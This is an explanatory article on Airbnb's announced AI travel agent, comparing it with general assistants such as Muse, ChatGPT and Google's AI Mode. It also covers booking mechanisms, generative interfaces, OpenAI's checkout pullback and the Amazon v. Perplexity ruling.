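# Airbnb's planned AI travel agent

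## What Airbnb announced in November 2026

Airbnb, an American online marketplace for places to stay, said in its third-quarter shareholder letter and earnings call on 5 November 2026 that it is developing an AI agent for travel. The agent would help people choose a destination, find and compare homes there and, later, book them. Airbnb plans to start releasing it to guests in the first half of 2027, and expects it to "eventually" help plan whole trips.

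Airbnb has not launched the agent, so the company's statements about it describe plans. Airbnb's existing AI support assistant, which answers customer-service questions, is a different product.

### Airbnb's business

Hosts use Airbnb to rent out houses, flats and spare rooms, which the company does not own. Each host sets a price and keeps a calendar of free dates. A guest searches by place and date, picks a home and pays Airbnb, which keeps a fee and passes the rest to the host. Airbnb (2025) dates its founding to 2007 and counts more than 5 million hosts and more than 2 billion guest arrivals since then. Morningstar's *Airbnb Inc*, a company profile, puts the number of active listings above 8 million, in almost every country. North America accounted for 45% of revenue in 2024, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa for another 37%.

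Airbnb earns all of its revenue from fees on online bookings, according to Morningstar. An agent that helps someone plan a holiday therefore earns the company nothing until that person books through Airbnb.

Gross booking value is the total that guests commit to pay for bookings made in a period, including hosts' earnings, fees and taxes. A platform's take rate is its revenue divided by its gross booking value, or roughly the share of each booking that it keeps. Airbnb's take rate varies by season because the company counts a booking's value when the guest books and its own revenue when the stay begins. For the first quarter of 2026, when many people were booking summer trips, Airbnb (2026) reported revenue of $2.7 billion on gross booking value of nearly $30 billion, a take rate of about 9%. In the third quarter, when many of those guests travelled, the take rate was nearly 18%. The full-year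 rate is between the two.

In the third quarter (July to September), revenue rose 18.9% to $4.87 billion and gross booking value rose 21% to $27.7 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Airbnb Q3 2026* (2026). Guests booked 155 million nights and seats, a seat being one person's place on an activity such as a tour or a class. That was 16% more than a year earlier, compared with growth of 10% in the second quarter. Exchange rates lifted revenue growth slightly, and 金融界's *爱彼迎(ABNB.US)Q3全面加速* (2026) reported growth of 16% at constant rates. Net income rose 38% to $1.89 billion, partly because of a lower tax charge. Airbnb raised its forecast for full-year revenue growth to the high teens and approved up to $12 billion more in share buybacks.

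Brian Chesky, Airbnb's co-founder and chief executive, said, "We're back in growth mode." The planned agent contributed nothing to these figures, but they show that Airbnb can afford to build it.

Airbnb is also expanding what it offers, which affects how much of a trip the agent could arrange. In August 2025, Chesky told analysts that Airbnb was building a platform of "homes, services, experiences, hotels, of course, and much more" (Fortune, 2025). The Next Web reported that Airbnb began adding hotels, car rentals and luggage storage in 2026 (Dina, 2026). According to a May summary by S&P Global (2026), management was still working on how to present hotels and match the right rooms to the right users before a broader rollout.

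### Chatbots, agents and generative interfaces

Airbnb says it is building more than a chatbot. To see the difference, suppose someone wants a week by the sea in Portugal in June for two adults, two small children and a grandmother who cannot manage stairs.

A chatbot answers in text using a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of writing to produce new text. The chatbot might name four towns for a traveller, explain which beaches have calm water and suggest asking hosts about steps at the entrance. The traveller then searches a booking site.

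An AI agent also uses a language model, but the model can operate other software and work through a job in several steps. It could search the listings for homes that sleep five on the right dates, check the reviews for mentions of stairs, drop the unsuitable homes, add up the full price of the rest and present a shortlist. With permission, it could then make the booking. Each step depends on the one before, so an early mistake, such as searching the wrong week, affects every later step. An agent's mistakes can also be more serious than a chatbot's bad advice, because an agent with access to a payment card can book the wrong house.

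Chatbots and agents are not clearly separated, since many products that people call chatbots can now search the web or fill in a form. The important details about Airbnb's planned agent are which actions it can take and on whose authority.

A generative interface is a screen that software assembles for each request from ready-made parts. On an ordinary website, designers decide in advance what each page looks like, and every visitor gets much the same search results and filters. With a generative interface, the family going to Portugal might get a map of single-storey homes near the beach, with photographs of the entrances beside it, and a group of friends who cannot agree on a weekend might get a shared calendar. Airbnb has promised an agent and a generative interface together, although an agent can also reply in plain text, and a generative interface could be added to an ordinary search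 engine.

### What the planned agent would do

*Airbnb accélère sa croissance et renforce ses investissements dans l’IA* (2026), from the French technology publication Le Monde Informatique, gives the most detailed list of tasks: the agent should help users look for a destination, find homes that fit their criteria, compare the options and, "à terme" (in time), make bookings. Chesky stressed that preparing a trip involves more than a conversation, so the interface will combine chat with maps, photographs, comparisons and suggested itineraries.

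In *Airbnb*, a 16 November article for the trade site Tourism Review, Theodore Slate adds that the interface will draw on hundreds of components and should make it easier for groups to reach a decision. He also writes that, because Airbnb controls the booking process, it wants the agent to help during the trip with reservation changes, payment problems, refunds and rebooking. Begeek's *Face aux IA généralistes, Airbnb veut imposer son propre assistant de voyage* (2026) likewise describes an agent that accompanies travellers before, during and after a booking and whose duties include customer support. Much of this is close to what the support assistant already does. The published accounts do not make clear whether Airbnb will merge the older tool into the new one or keep the two separate behind a single screen.

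Some of the planning tasks also overlap with features that guests can already use. According to Slate, these include voice search for properties, suggested filters, automatic summaries of listings and side-by-side comparison. TechRadar covered one update under the headline *Airbnb’s latest update brings AI search, easier property comparisons, and more services*. A first version of the agent could therefore consist largely of existing tools that a traveller uses through one conversation. That would be useful, but more modest than an agent that plans a whole holiday.

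Airbnb plans to begin offering the agent to guests in the first half of 2027, according to 凤凰网's digest of the results, *Airbnb三季度营收49亿美元同比增19%，新增120亿美元回购授权* (2026). Le Monde Informatique also describes the start of a rollout. A test with a small group of guests in June 2027 would fit that wording. Other coverage is more definite. Begeek writes that Airbnb "will launch" the agent in the first half of 2027, and the summary line on Slate's article narrows the timing to the spring.

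The more ambitious functions have no date. In *Airbnb is threatening to launch an AI travel agent next year*, Moon (2026) summarised the company's position by writing that the agent "will eventually be able to help plan your whole trip". Le Monde Informatique similarly qualifies booking, writing that the agent "could" in time let users organise several parts of a stay from one place. Slate describes a single tool for search, comparison and booking without such a qualifier.

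Read strictly, the announcement commits Airbnb to releasing some version of the agent to some guests by the end of June 2027. That version will most likely help with destinations and homes. Booking may come with it or later, and whole-trip planning is an ambition. A first release that only finds and compares homes would therefore be on schedule but leave most of the larger promise unfulfilled.

### What Airbnb has not disclosed

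The accounts of the announcement do not include a price, a list of countries, the name of the underlying language model, any mention of flights, or rules for when the agent must stop and ask.

Price may be the least troubling of these gaps. Airbnb earns its money from bookings, so it has an obvious reason to offer the agent for free and recover the cost through fees, though it has not committed to doing so.

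Airbnb's support assistant works in more than 50 languages, but its extension to spoken support is due in the United States, according to Le Monde Informatique. It would not be surprising if Airbnb also staggered the planned agent's release by country, so "the first half of 2027" might not apply everywhere.

Chesky founded and controls a separate AI lab, and Airbnb's quarterly filing, published on the same day as the results, describes a deal between the two companies. Dina reports that the lab paid Airbnb $7.1 million for some of Airbnb's intellectual property and to cover certain expenses. In return, Airbnb may join the lab's future funding rounds and receives a licence to use some of the lab's technology in its business. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta before becoming Airbnb's technology chief in January 2026, also works for the lab and holds a stake in it. A committee of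 independent directors approved the arrangement. The filing does not name the lab or describe what it is building, so the planned agent might run on the lab's technology, a model from one of the large AI companies, or a mixture of the two.

A "whole trip" often includes flights, but most of the tasks in the announcement concern where to go and where to sleep, and Airbnb's additions in 2026 have been hotels, cars and luggage storage. For a family flying to Portugal, the price and times of flights may decide the dates, and the dates decide which homes are free. An agent without access to flight information would leave the family to work out those dates elsewhere. According to Le Monde Informatique, Chesky spoke of connecting different services through common protocols and application programming interfaces (the standard means by which one company's software sends requests to another's). Airbnb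 could in principle add flights this way without selling them itself, but it has not announced a plan to do so.

The most consequential gap is how much the agent can do without the guest's approval. "Making a booking" could mean that the agent fills in the details and the guest presses the button to pay, which is a small step beyond an ordinary checkout page, or that the guest sets a budget and the agent pays on its own. After the booking, the agent might only explain the refund policy, or it might cancel one home and rebook another while the guest is on a plane. Each reading calls for different safeguards and leaves a different person responsible when something goes wrong. Slate ends by questioning how much control travellers will want to hand over when Airbnb itself says it wants to keep the fun of searching and choosing.

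### Three views of who should plan the trip

The announcement reflects a disagreement about where AI travel planning should happen. Airbnb's view is that the travel platform should build its own agent, since the platform holds the listings, takes the payment and handles problems during the stay. In August 2025, Chesky told analysts that people would not simply have an outside agent book their Airbnb "because we're not a commodity", though he thought such agents might be "very interesting lead generation", meaning a source of new customers, Fortune reported. A second view is that planning should happen in a general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, because travellers would rather ask one assistant that knows their calendar and can search every airline and hotel than learn a new agent for each company. The third view is that a travel company should build its own agent and also sell through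 other companies' agents, using connectors, which are agreed technical links that let an assistant search a company's offers or act on its service. This approach has an obvious appeal for online travel agencies such as Booking.com and Expedia, which sell other firms' rooms, flights and cars, because much of their stock is already on sale elsewhere. Airbnb justifies its different approach largely by claiming to be a different kind of business.

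## Airbnb's case for an agent built for travel

Chesky thinks a typed conversation is poorly suited to choosing a place to stay, because people look at pictures, discuss them with whoever is coming along, change their minds about the town, and often enjoy the process. He also thinks a company with its own listings, reviews, hosts and payment system can build something better than an AI company can.

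According to Begeek, Chesky told analysts on the November call that nobody will use one AI agent for everything. He said two tools, Muse and Instinct, are good at simple jobs such as booking a restaurant table or an appointment. He argued that trips are different because people look forward to them and enjoy the search. Airbnb says 80% of travellers like spending time preparing for their trips. If so, an agent that returns a finished booking in ten seconds would take away something most travellers enjoy.

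### The objections to chatbots

Chesky gave his most detailed criticism of chatbots in May 2026, on Airbnb's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), after an analyst asked what the company had learned from testing AI search. He said nobody had yet worked out AI for travel or online shopping, and the chatbot "as it's currently constructed today" did not work for either.

He began with the amount of text. Language models produce text, but most online shopping depends on photographs. If a chatbot describes a kitchen as bright and modern, a guest can use a photograph to judge whether it is. Photographs may also show a step at the front door that the host didn't think to mention.

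Chatbot users also have to type everything. Chesky pointed out that moving a price slider is much easier than writing a message to ask for a different price. Designers call using a slider direct manipulation, because the user acts on something on the screen and sees the result at once. A family unsure whether to spend €1,800 or €2,200 can drag the slider back and forth and watch homes appear and disappear, while in a chat they would have to send a message and wait each time. Typing is better for requests that no designer anticipated, such as a house quiet enough for a baby to nap in the afternoon, which is a reason to offer both, as Airbnb intends to.

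Homes are also harder to compare in a chatbot. Chesky said Paris has tens of thousands of Airbnb homes, possibly more than 100,000. A chatbot tends to offer three, and as the user asks for more, the home they liked soon ends up far up the thread. An ordinary website's results page shows more homes at a time and keeps them in place while the user looks around. Users don't compare all 100,000 homes there either, since a ranking system decides which ones appear first.

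Almost all Airbnb bookings involve several guests, but Chesky described chatbots as mainly "single player". One person types the questions and sends screenshots to the other guests, who reply in a different app. Shared planning would let everyone add homes to a shared shortlist or reject them. A general assistant could probably address this objection more easily than the other objections, because messaging apps have had group chats for years.

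Finally, Chesky said that chatbots are not "map-native", meaning that they are not designed around a map. "Ten minutes from the beach" could mean a ten-minute walk or a ten-minute drive. On a map, a guest can see that a cheaper home is on the wrong side of a main road.

These are good objections to a text-only conversation, but weaker ones to general assistants, which can also display photographs, maps and sliders. Chesky allows for that with his qualification "as it's currently constructed today". He also acknowledged on the same call that visitors who reach Airbnb from ChatGPT are more likely to book than visitors from Google, so a chatbot seems to be useful for at least part of the search.

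### What Airbnb's usage figures show

Airbnb supports the argument with figures on customer behaviour. Le Monde Informatique reports that, according to the company, more than 75% of travellers consult the platform's maps when choosing where to stay, more than 90% look through several photographs, and 70% read reviews before booking.

The figures describe what guests rely on when they use Airbnb's current app and website, which are built around photographs and maps. People who open a listing see the photographs first, so it is not surprising that nine in ten look at several. The figures cannot show what the same guests would do with a good agent that had already checked the distance to the beach and ruled out homes with stairs.

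In May, Chesky said that guests liked seeing a hundred reviews on a listing but had no time to read them all, so Airbnb added AI-written summaries. Many guests apparently wanted to know what the reviews said and were content for software to do some of the reading. Before the change, a high rate of review reading might have looked like proof that people wanted to read reviews.

Photographs are harder to replace because the appeal of a living room depends partly on taste, which a guest may not be able to describe until they see a room they dislike. Maps are probably somewhere in between. An agent can calculate the walk to the beach, but a family that has not decided whether the beach or the old town matters more may need to see both on a map. The figures therefore give some support to an agent that shows pictures and maps, but little to the idea that people want to do all the searching themselves.

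The 80% figure for people who like preparing a trip has a similar weakness. A person can enjoy looking at houses by the sea but hate working out which are free in the same week. An agent could check the dates and leave the browsing to the traveler.

A better test would assign guests at random to the ordinary search page, a text-only agent or an agent with maps and photographs, all using the same listings. Airbnb could then compare how long guests took, how often they booked, how many cancelled and how satisfied they were after the stay. The three published percentages do not come from a comparison like this.

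### How a generative interface works

Airbnb's answer to the chatbot's faults is the generative interface, which Chesky described in November as the right display at the right moment. Airbnb has not published its planned agent's architecture, so the steps below describe the general method for building such a system, and the details of Airbnb's version may differ.

The family of five going to Portugal, whose grandmother cannot manage stairs, now also has a fixed budget of €2,100 for the home, including fees. A parent types or speaks the request in ordinary language.

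A language model then turns the request into a structured search, which is a set of fields that a database can use. It might produce something like this:

| What the family asked for | What the search receives |
|---|---|
| A week in June | Seven nights, with any arrival date from 1 to 23 June |
| Five people, two of them small children | Five guests, with a cot or child's bed preferred |
| By the sea in Portugal | Portuguese coast, no more than 1 km from a beach |
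| No stairs for the grandmother | Step-free entrance, with a bedroom and bathroom on the same floor |
| €2,100 at most | Total price, including fees, of €2,100 or less |

Several of these entries are guesses. The family never mentioned one kilometre, and the model had to classify the stairs as a requirement and the cot as a preference. A careful system would display these assumptions so the family could correct them.

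In the next step, retrieval, the search engine finds homes that match the fields and returns their prices, free dates, locations, photographs and reviews. Conventional software can do this. Taking prices and dates from the database matters because a language model could invent them if asked to supply them from memory.

The budget shows why the calculation should also happen in ordinary code. In a made-up example, one home costs €250 a night plus a €100 cleaning fee, another costs €265 a night plus €80 for cleaning, and a service fee adds 12% to each. Seven nights in the first home cost €1,750, or €1,850 with cleaning and €2,072 with the service fee. The second home comes to €2,167. Someone who divides the €2,100 budget by seven and searches for homes under €300 a night would find both, but only the first is within the budget.

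Once it has the results, the model chooses the parts of the screen from a catalogue that describes each part and lists the data it needs. For this family, the model might select a map of the matching homes, a row of photographs showing each entrance, a calendar with the cheapest weeks marked, and a table comparing total prices. It would output a short specification, such as "map, with these eight homes" and "calendar, with these 23 arrival dates". Ordinary software can check that each part exists and that each home is in the search results before anything appears.

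The app then draws the screen and fills it with the listings' current data. Many guests will see it on a phone, since people booked 63% of Airbnb's nights through its app in the first quarter of 2026. A phone has little room for a map, a calendar and a table together, so the order the model puts them in affects what the family notices.

In the last step, the family's edits go back into the system. If a parent drags the budget up to €2,200, the app can change one field, run the search again and add the €2,167 home without using the language model. If the grandmother writes that she likes the second house but wants to be nearer a café, the model has to interpret her comment and produce a new search. The system also needs to record earlier choices so that a home the family has rejected does not reappear on every new screen.

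A mistake can enter at any of these stages. The model may misread the request, a host may have wrongly marked a home as step-free, or the screen may leave out a fact that would have changed the family's mind. A polished display can make such mistakes harder to spot than in a paragraph of text, because a home on a neat map looks as if somebody has checked it.

### Experiments comparing generated screens with chat

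In one of the main experiments on this idea, Google researchers Leviathan, Valevski, Kalman and colleagues (2025, *Generative UI*) gave a language model detailed instructions and tools for web search and making images. The model wrote a complete interactive web page for each request. Human raters compared these pages with other answers to the same requests, including plain text, the formatted text typical of a chatbot, the top Google search result and a page built by a human expert.

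The raters strongly preferred the generated pages to the text answers. They liked the experts' pages best, but the generated pages were at least comparable in about half of cases. Newer models did substantially better than older ones, so the quality of a generated page depends heavily on the model.

The comparison ignored waiting time, a serious omission for travel search. Google's system sometimes took a minute or more to produce a page, and some pages contained errors. A minute may be acceptable for a science lesson that someone will study for half an hour, but it is much too long for a family checking what changes if they leave on Sunday instead of Saturday.

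Airbnb may avoid much of this delay. Google's model wrote the code for each page from scratch, while Airbnb plans to assemble screens from parts that its designers have already made. A model needs far less output to choose a map and name eight homes than to program a map. Designers can also test each part in advance, which limits what can go wrong, but the system can only show screens that can be built from these parts. Neither Google's strong results nor its delays therefore apply directly to Airbnb's method. Models have also improved a good deal since the 2025 tests.

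*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference with a different system, which first makes a structured plan, then writes the interface and revises it over several rounds. People preferred the result to a conventional chat answer in more than 70% of cases.

Both experiments support Chesky's complaint about text, but neither used Airbnb's listings or asked people to spend their own money. They also don't show that the answer people preferred would lead to a better holiday. A rater can like an attractive page of beach houses without finding out whether the houses are available or whether the grandmother can get through the door.

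They also show that other companies can use the method. Google began introducing generated interfaces in its Gemini app and in Search in November 2025. If travellers need visual, interactive screens, a general assistant can offer them too, so Airbnb's case has to rest on things that it cannot easily copy.

### What Airbnb has that an outside agent lacks

*Airbnb says a third of its customer support is now handled* (Perez, 2026) reports that Chesky named three such things in February 2026: verified identities, Airbnb's own reviews and the ability to message hosts. Messaging could be especially useful to the family going to Portugal. If the listings don't show whether the entrance has a step, an agent inside Airbnb could ask the host, while an agent that can only read public web pages would have to guess or leave the question to the family.

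Airbnb can also draw on a guest's past bookings as well as current clicks, because everyone who books must have an account and a verified identity, Chesky said in May. In his example, someone who sometimes books hotels searches at the last minute for one night on a business trip, and Airbnb would probably show them hotels. It would show the same person homes for a week in Tuscany with four other guests. This gives Airbnb an advantage over an assistant with no information about the traveller, though a smaller one over an assistant that already has the traveller's calendar and email.

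Chesky's argument rests on his claim that Airbnb is not selling a commodity. Many sellers offer the same standard hotel room, so an outside agent can look for the lowest price and book with any of them. Many Airbnb homes are unlike any other on the site, and an agent trying to book a particular one may have to go through Airbnb.

Airbnb's expansion into hotels complicates that claim. *Airbnb embraces a paradox* (Lichtenberg, 2025) described hotels as a cornerstone of the company's growth strategy. Airbnb is concentrating on boutique and independent hotels, which are more distinctive than large chains, but these hotels can still sell the same rooms through other sites. According to chief financial officer Ellie Mertz, hotels made up a single-digit percentage of nights on Airbnb in May 2026, and their main measures were growing more than twice as fast as those of the whole business. The argument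 from uniqueness is strong for most of what Airbnb sells today, but it will weaken if hotels become a large share of the business.

### Changes, refunds and problems during the stay

Chesky's other main argument is about problems that arise after booking, such as changed plans, failed payments and cancellations by hosts. Airbnb wants the planned agent to help with these and, Begeek reports, to give access to safety support at any hour. Airbnb says its nearly 20 years of connecting hosts and guests will help it train an agent for this work.

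These problems are a normal part of the business. Mertz said in May that cancellations linked to the conflict in the Middle East had slowed growth in March, and Airbnb estimated that the conflict reduced first-quarter growth in nights booked by about one percentage point. Roughly 20% of gross booking value that quarter came from Reserve Now, Pay Later. Because this option moves the guest's payment closer to the stay, a card can fail weeks after the family thought it had finished planning.

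Chesky regards customer service as the hardest problem in AI and says Airbnb started there for that reason, while many competitors started with advice on where to travel. A support system has to answer quickly without inventing policies. It may need to use two languages in one conversation, because the guest and the host do not always share one. It has to protect personal data and recognise when a case, especially one involving safety, needs a human. Chesky said the system must also apply nearly 100 company policies and consider how Airbnb settled earlier cases. Airbnb's support assistant already resolves some support cases without a human.

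If the family's host cancels five days before the trip, an agent run by Airbnb could see the cancellation immediately, start the refund, search for step-free homes still available that week and ask the new host about the entrance. It could do all this within one system, using the original booking and the family's earlier choices. An outside agent might learn of the cancellation only from an email, and would then have to ask Airbnb for each of the other steps.

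Airbnb largely controls how much of this an outside agent could do. If it offered a connector for changes and refunds, another company's assistant could submit the family's request and report the answer. Airbnb would still have to decide who should pay when a guest and a host disagreed, because it holds the money and sets the rules. The service argument is therefore a strong reason for Airbnb to run the system that settles problems, but a weaker reason for the family to plan the trip with Airbnb's agent, since a different assistant could pass problems to Airbnb.

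The advantage also covers only what the family bought through Airbnb. In May, Chesky said flights were "on the table" but that the company had nothing to announce. If an airline cancels the flight to Portugal, Airbnb's agent can change the house dates, provided the host and the calendar allow it, but it can't rebook the flight. An assistant with access to both bookings could look for a new flight and check the house dates at the same time.

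## The case for one general assistant that also books travel

The makers of general assistants argue that the assistant a traveller already uses for everything else should also handle every part of a trip.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a very broad version of this argument in August 2026, when he described an agent that works "24/7 on your behalf" in every part of life (Osmonbekov, 2026). A month later Meta released Muse, one of the two tools Chesky described in November as good at simple jobs. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), people can message Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it can open a browser, fill in forms and book travel for them.

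### What the assistant already knows

A general assistant may have a good deal of information about a trip before the user mentions it. Meta says Muse remembers details that a person has brought up only once. ChatGPT can draw on past conversations and, if the user connects them, on email and calendars. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list Gmail among these connections and, since late October, Apple's iCloud mail and calendar. The stated aim is that "you don't have to repeat yourself as often".

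For the family going to Portugal, a general assistant could find the school holidays in a parent's calendar and the flight times in a confirmation email. It might also use a conversation from the spring about the grandmother's knee to look for step-free rooms without a reminder. The family would have to tell Airbnb's planned agent most of this.

A general assistant can also search more widely than Airbnb's planned agent, which will presumably search only what Airbnb sells. Google's AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, shows flight prices from more than 300 airlines and travel sites, according to *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search* (Byers, 2026). AI Mode can also show what some flights and hotels cost in loyalty points, which helps someone decide whether to spend money or miles.

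Fares and room rates change over weeks, so it helps if software keeps checking them. AI Mode can email a user when a fare changes, Muse continues longer tasks after the user closes the app, and ChatGPT can check the web on a schedule. A family that has not chosen a week in June could stop checking fares themselves and come back when one drops.

Habit may matter as much as any of these functions. A family that takes one long holiday a year might use a general assistant every day, but they would open a travel company's agent too rarely to get used to it, and it would have little chance to learn their tastes.

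Most of these advantages depend on how much access people grant and on whether the assistant uses old information sensibly, since an inbox with ten years of bookings also includes the holidays that went badly. Mario Gavira, marketing chief of the travel company Travelier, told the trade site PhocusWire that Meta's "poor privacy record" made it very difficult to let its agents act on their own. Meta says it does not share Muse conversations with its advertising systems and that users choose which apps Muse can reach.

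### What the main assistants could book in late 2026

According to Byers, OpenAI and Meta, the three products could do quite different things by the end of October 2026. PhocusWire adds detail on flights in Muse.

| | Google AI Mode | ChatGPT | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Compares and tracks prices, then links to the seller | Travel companies' apps, or an agent that uses websites | Books through a connector or on an airline's website |
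| Hotels | Books with ten partners | Travel companies' apps, or an agent that uses websites | Can use a hotel's website; a connector is planned |
| Restaurants | Finds tables and links to booking sites | Shows free tables from OpenTable, Resy and Yelp | Can use a restaurant's website |
| Availability | Hotel booking in the US, in English; price tracking in more than 180 countries | Restaurants on all plans; signing in to websites on the web and mobile for Plus and Pro subscribers | US only |

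In November 2025, Google introduced restaurant booking across the US and promised that people would later be able to finish booking flights and hotels in AI Mode (*New ways to plan travel with AI in Search*). Restaurant booking reached the UK in April 2026 (Clemence, 2026, *Booking restaurants in the UK just got easier with AI in Search*). Google added hotel booking on 27 August. It has not added flight booking, which Byers told PhocusWire it was "still actively thinking about".

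OpenAI added restaurants to ChatGPT on 10 August. Users give a place, time and party size, then pick an available table. The release notes up to 30 October list no built-in equivalent for hotels or flights. A ChatGPT user who wants a room has to use either a travel company's app inside ChatGPT or ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks. Since 25 August, ChatGPT Work has been able to continue a task on some websites after the user signs in. OpenAI says the agent always asks for confirmation before completing a reservation or payment.

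Muse can find flights, but it needs better access to hotel data. When PhocusWire asked it for nonstop flights from Atlanta to London, it collected options from airline websites and from Duffel, a British company whose software connects to airlines' booking systems. Duffel plans to add accommodation later. Ira Vouk, who founded the AI Hospitality Alliance, said about connecting an assistant to hotels' rates and available rooms, "nobody has solved for that yet but Google".

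The agent Zuckerberg described therefore exists only as separate parts. Someone who wants to pay for a flight and a hotel in one conversation can try Muse, but it would have to book the room through the hotel's own website, which is the least predictable method.

### Three ways to reach a booking

Once an assistant has found a hotel, it can give the traveller a link, send the order through a connector, or operate the seller's website. Suppose the family going to Portugal lives in Boston, lands in Lisbon late at night, and needs one night in a hotel with a lift before driving to the coast.

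When a parent asks ChatGPT for a suitable room using Expedia's app inside the conversation, the app passes the search to Expedia and brings back live prices, available rooms and an interactive map. Travel Weekly's *Online agencies build travel-planning apps in ChatGPT* explains that the app uses the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting language models to outside data and tools. To book, the parent clicks through to Expedia. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to all approved travel brands, Hospitality Today's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT to third-party travel apps* described this handover as the usual arrangement.

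On Expedia's site, the parent checks the dates, enters the guests' names and pays. Expedia or the hotel takes the money, and both need the booking details. OpenAI has the conversation that led to the booking. If the hotel cannot find the reservation, the family complains to Expedia. If ChatGPT searched for the wrong night, the parent can still notice, because the seller shows the date again before payment. If the parent misses the error, the family has to sort it out with the seller, under the seller's cancellation rules.

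AI Mode has a connector that takes the order. The same request there produces a list of hotels with pictures and guest reviews. The parent picks one, chooses "Continue on Google" beside a partner's name, selects a room, reads the cancellation policy and pays with Google Pay. The partner is the merchant of record, the business that legally makes the sale and takes the payment. Byers writes that the partner also handles customer service.

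Byers told PhocusWire that Google sends the partner only the data relevant to the booking, not earlier searches or the AI Mode conversation. This is good for privacy, but it can leave the hotel without useful details. If a family has rejected four hotels because of stairs, for example, the receptionist at the one they book won't know to save them a room near the lift unless somebody adds a note to the booking.

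The partner must clearly fix the error when the hotel is overbooked or charges the wrong amount. Its duty is less clear when AI Mode misunderstands the request and the partner supplies exactly the room in the order. The parent will have approved the details on the screen, which gives the partner a reason to refuse a refund. Google's announcement does not cover this case.

Connectors are easier to build when companies agree on a commerce protocol, a shared set of rules for how an assistant requests prices, places orders and passes on permission to pay. Without one, a hotel chain might need a separate connection for every assistant. Google introduced its Universal Commerce Protocol in January 2026, but Byers said the hotel launch used a mix of connections and would rely on the protocol more as it grew.

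Muse's flight connector divides the work among more companies. When a user approves a flight, Stripe's Link wallet gives the airline a single-use card number. Duffel issues the booking under its own travel agency and provides support afterwards, while the airline is usually the merchant of record. Duffel's chief executive, Steve Domin, told PhocusWire that Meta is responsible for making sure users understand fare rules and booking restrictions. A family that learns too late that its ticket is non-refundable could reasonably contact Meta, Duffel or the airline first.

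If the Lisbon hotel has no connector, an agent can use its website roughly as a person would. The software captures an image of the page, the language model chooses an action, such as typing the arrival date, and the software carries it out and captures the page again. This could in principle work on any hotel's site, but hotels design these pages for people, and a pop-up or an unusual calendar can cause the agent to make mistakes.

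When the site needs a password, Muse and ChatGPT Work let the user type it, and both companies say the model cannot see it. Muse asks for approval before it pays. It can use a one-time card from Link, or the user can take over the screen and enter a card directly. The hotel then takes the payment and stores the guests' details as it would for any direct booking, and it may not know that software made the booking. Meta's system keeps a record of each action, which the user can inspect.

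The hotel must honour the booking, but it can point out that its page showed the date and terms correctly. Meta says Link's purchase protections apply to Muse. They provide free cover for damaged or lost items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases, but none of these obviously helps a family with a room booked for the wrong night.

OpenAI now supports an option between a connector and ordinary browsing. Since 31 August, the browser in ChatGPT's desktop app has worked with WebMCP, which lets a website offer an agent a list of tools. A hotel could offer a tool that searches by date, so the agent would not have to find the right box on the page. The hotel would have to build the tool first, so WebMCP needs the seller's cooperation, as a connector does.

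### OpenAI's attempt at checkout inside ChatGPT

OpenAI originally wanted people to buy things without leaving ChatGPT. On 29 September 2025 it introduced Instant Checkout for users in the US (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*). The feature used the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI developed with Stripe. Travel seemed a likely next step. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said people might in future book hotels in "one click" through ChatGPT, according to AltexSoft's *ChatGPT Can Inspire the Trip but OTAs Still Close the Sale*.

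By March 2026 OpenAI had moved Instant Checkout into the apps that other companies build for ChatGPT, and was concentrating its own work on helping people find and compare products. The Keyword reported that shoppers who chose something in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation now went to the retailer's own checkout. OpenAI kept the protocol in a smaller role, describing it in its notes for 24 March as the way ChatGPT gets product information from merchants.

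Skift's *ChatGPT Bails on Transactions* said bluntly that OpenAI pulled back because it could not get users to buy, even though it had built the technology. *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*, from the research firm Forrester, pointed out that sending shoppers back to merchants' websites makes ChatGPT a source of referrals, as search engines have always been. It also noted that OpenAI's statement included the word "temporary".

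The episode suggests that people may not want to pay in the same place they chat. It is weaker evidence about travel because, as Skift acknowledged, OpenAI had not explicitly targeted travel bookings. A traveller also has more to gain from a shared checkout than someone buying a lamp, since a trip can involve five sellers, each with its own forms. Google evidently thought hotels were worth trying, and launched its own version five months after OpenAI's retreat.

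OpenAI has also partly returned to purchases. ChatGPT Work can now complete a payment on a seller's website once the user confirms it. The seller keeps its own checkout page, and OpenAI does not have to persuade each merchant to join. However, merchants may not want the agent on their sites.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main American case on that question concerns shopping, but the result matters to Airbnb for similar reasons. Like Amazon, Airbnb requires customers to have accounts, and an outside agent would have to use a guest's account to book.

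Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet. Its built-in agent, the Assistant, can sign in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products would not be allowed to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's requests so that Amazon could recognise and block them, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

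On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant off Amazon while the case continued. About a week later, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August.

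The appeals court's reasoning depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the judges took access to mean entering a computer system, and read the law as concerned with people rather than software tools. Comet runs on the user's computer, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, and follows the instructions it receives about where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with Comet's help.

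The judges were also unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm, which included the possibility that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court as writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

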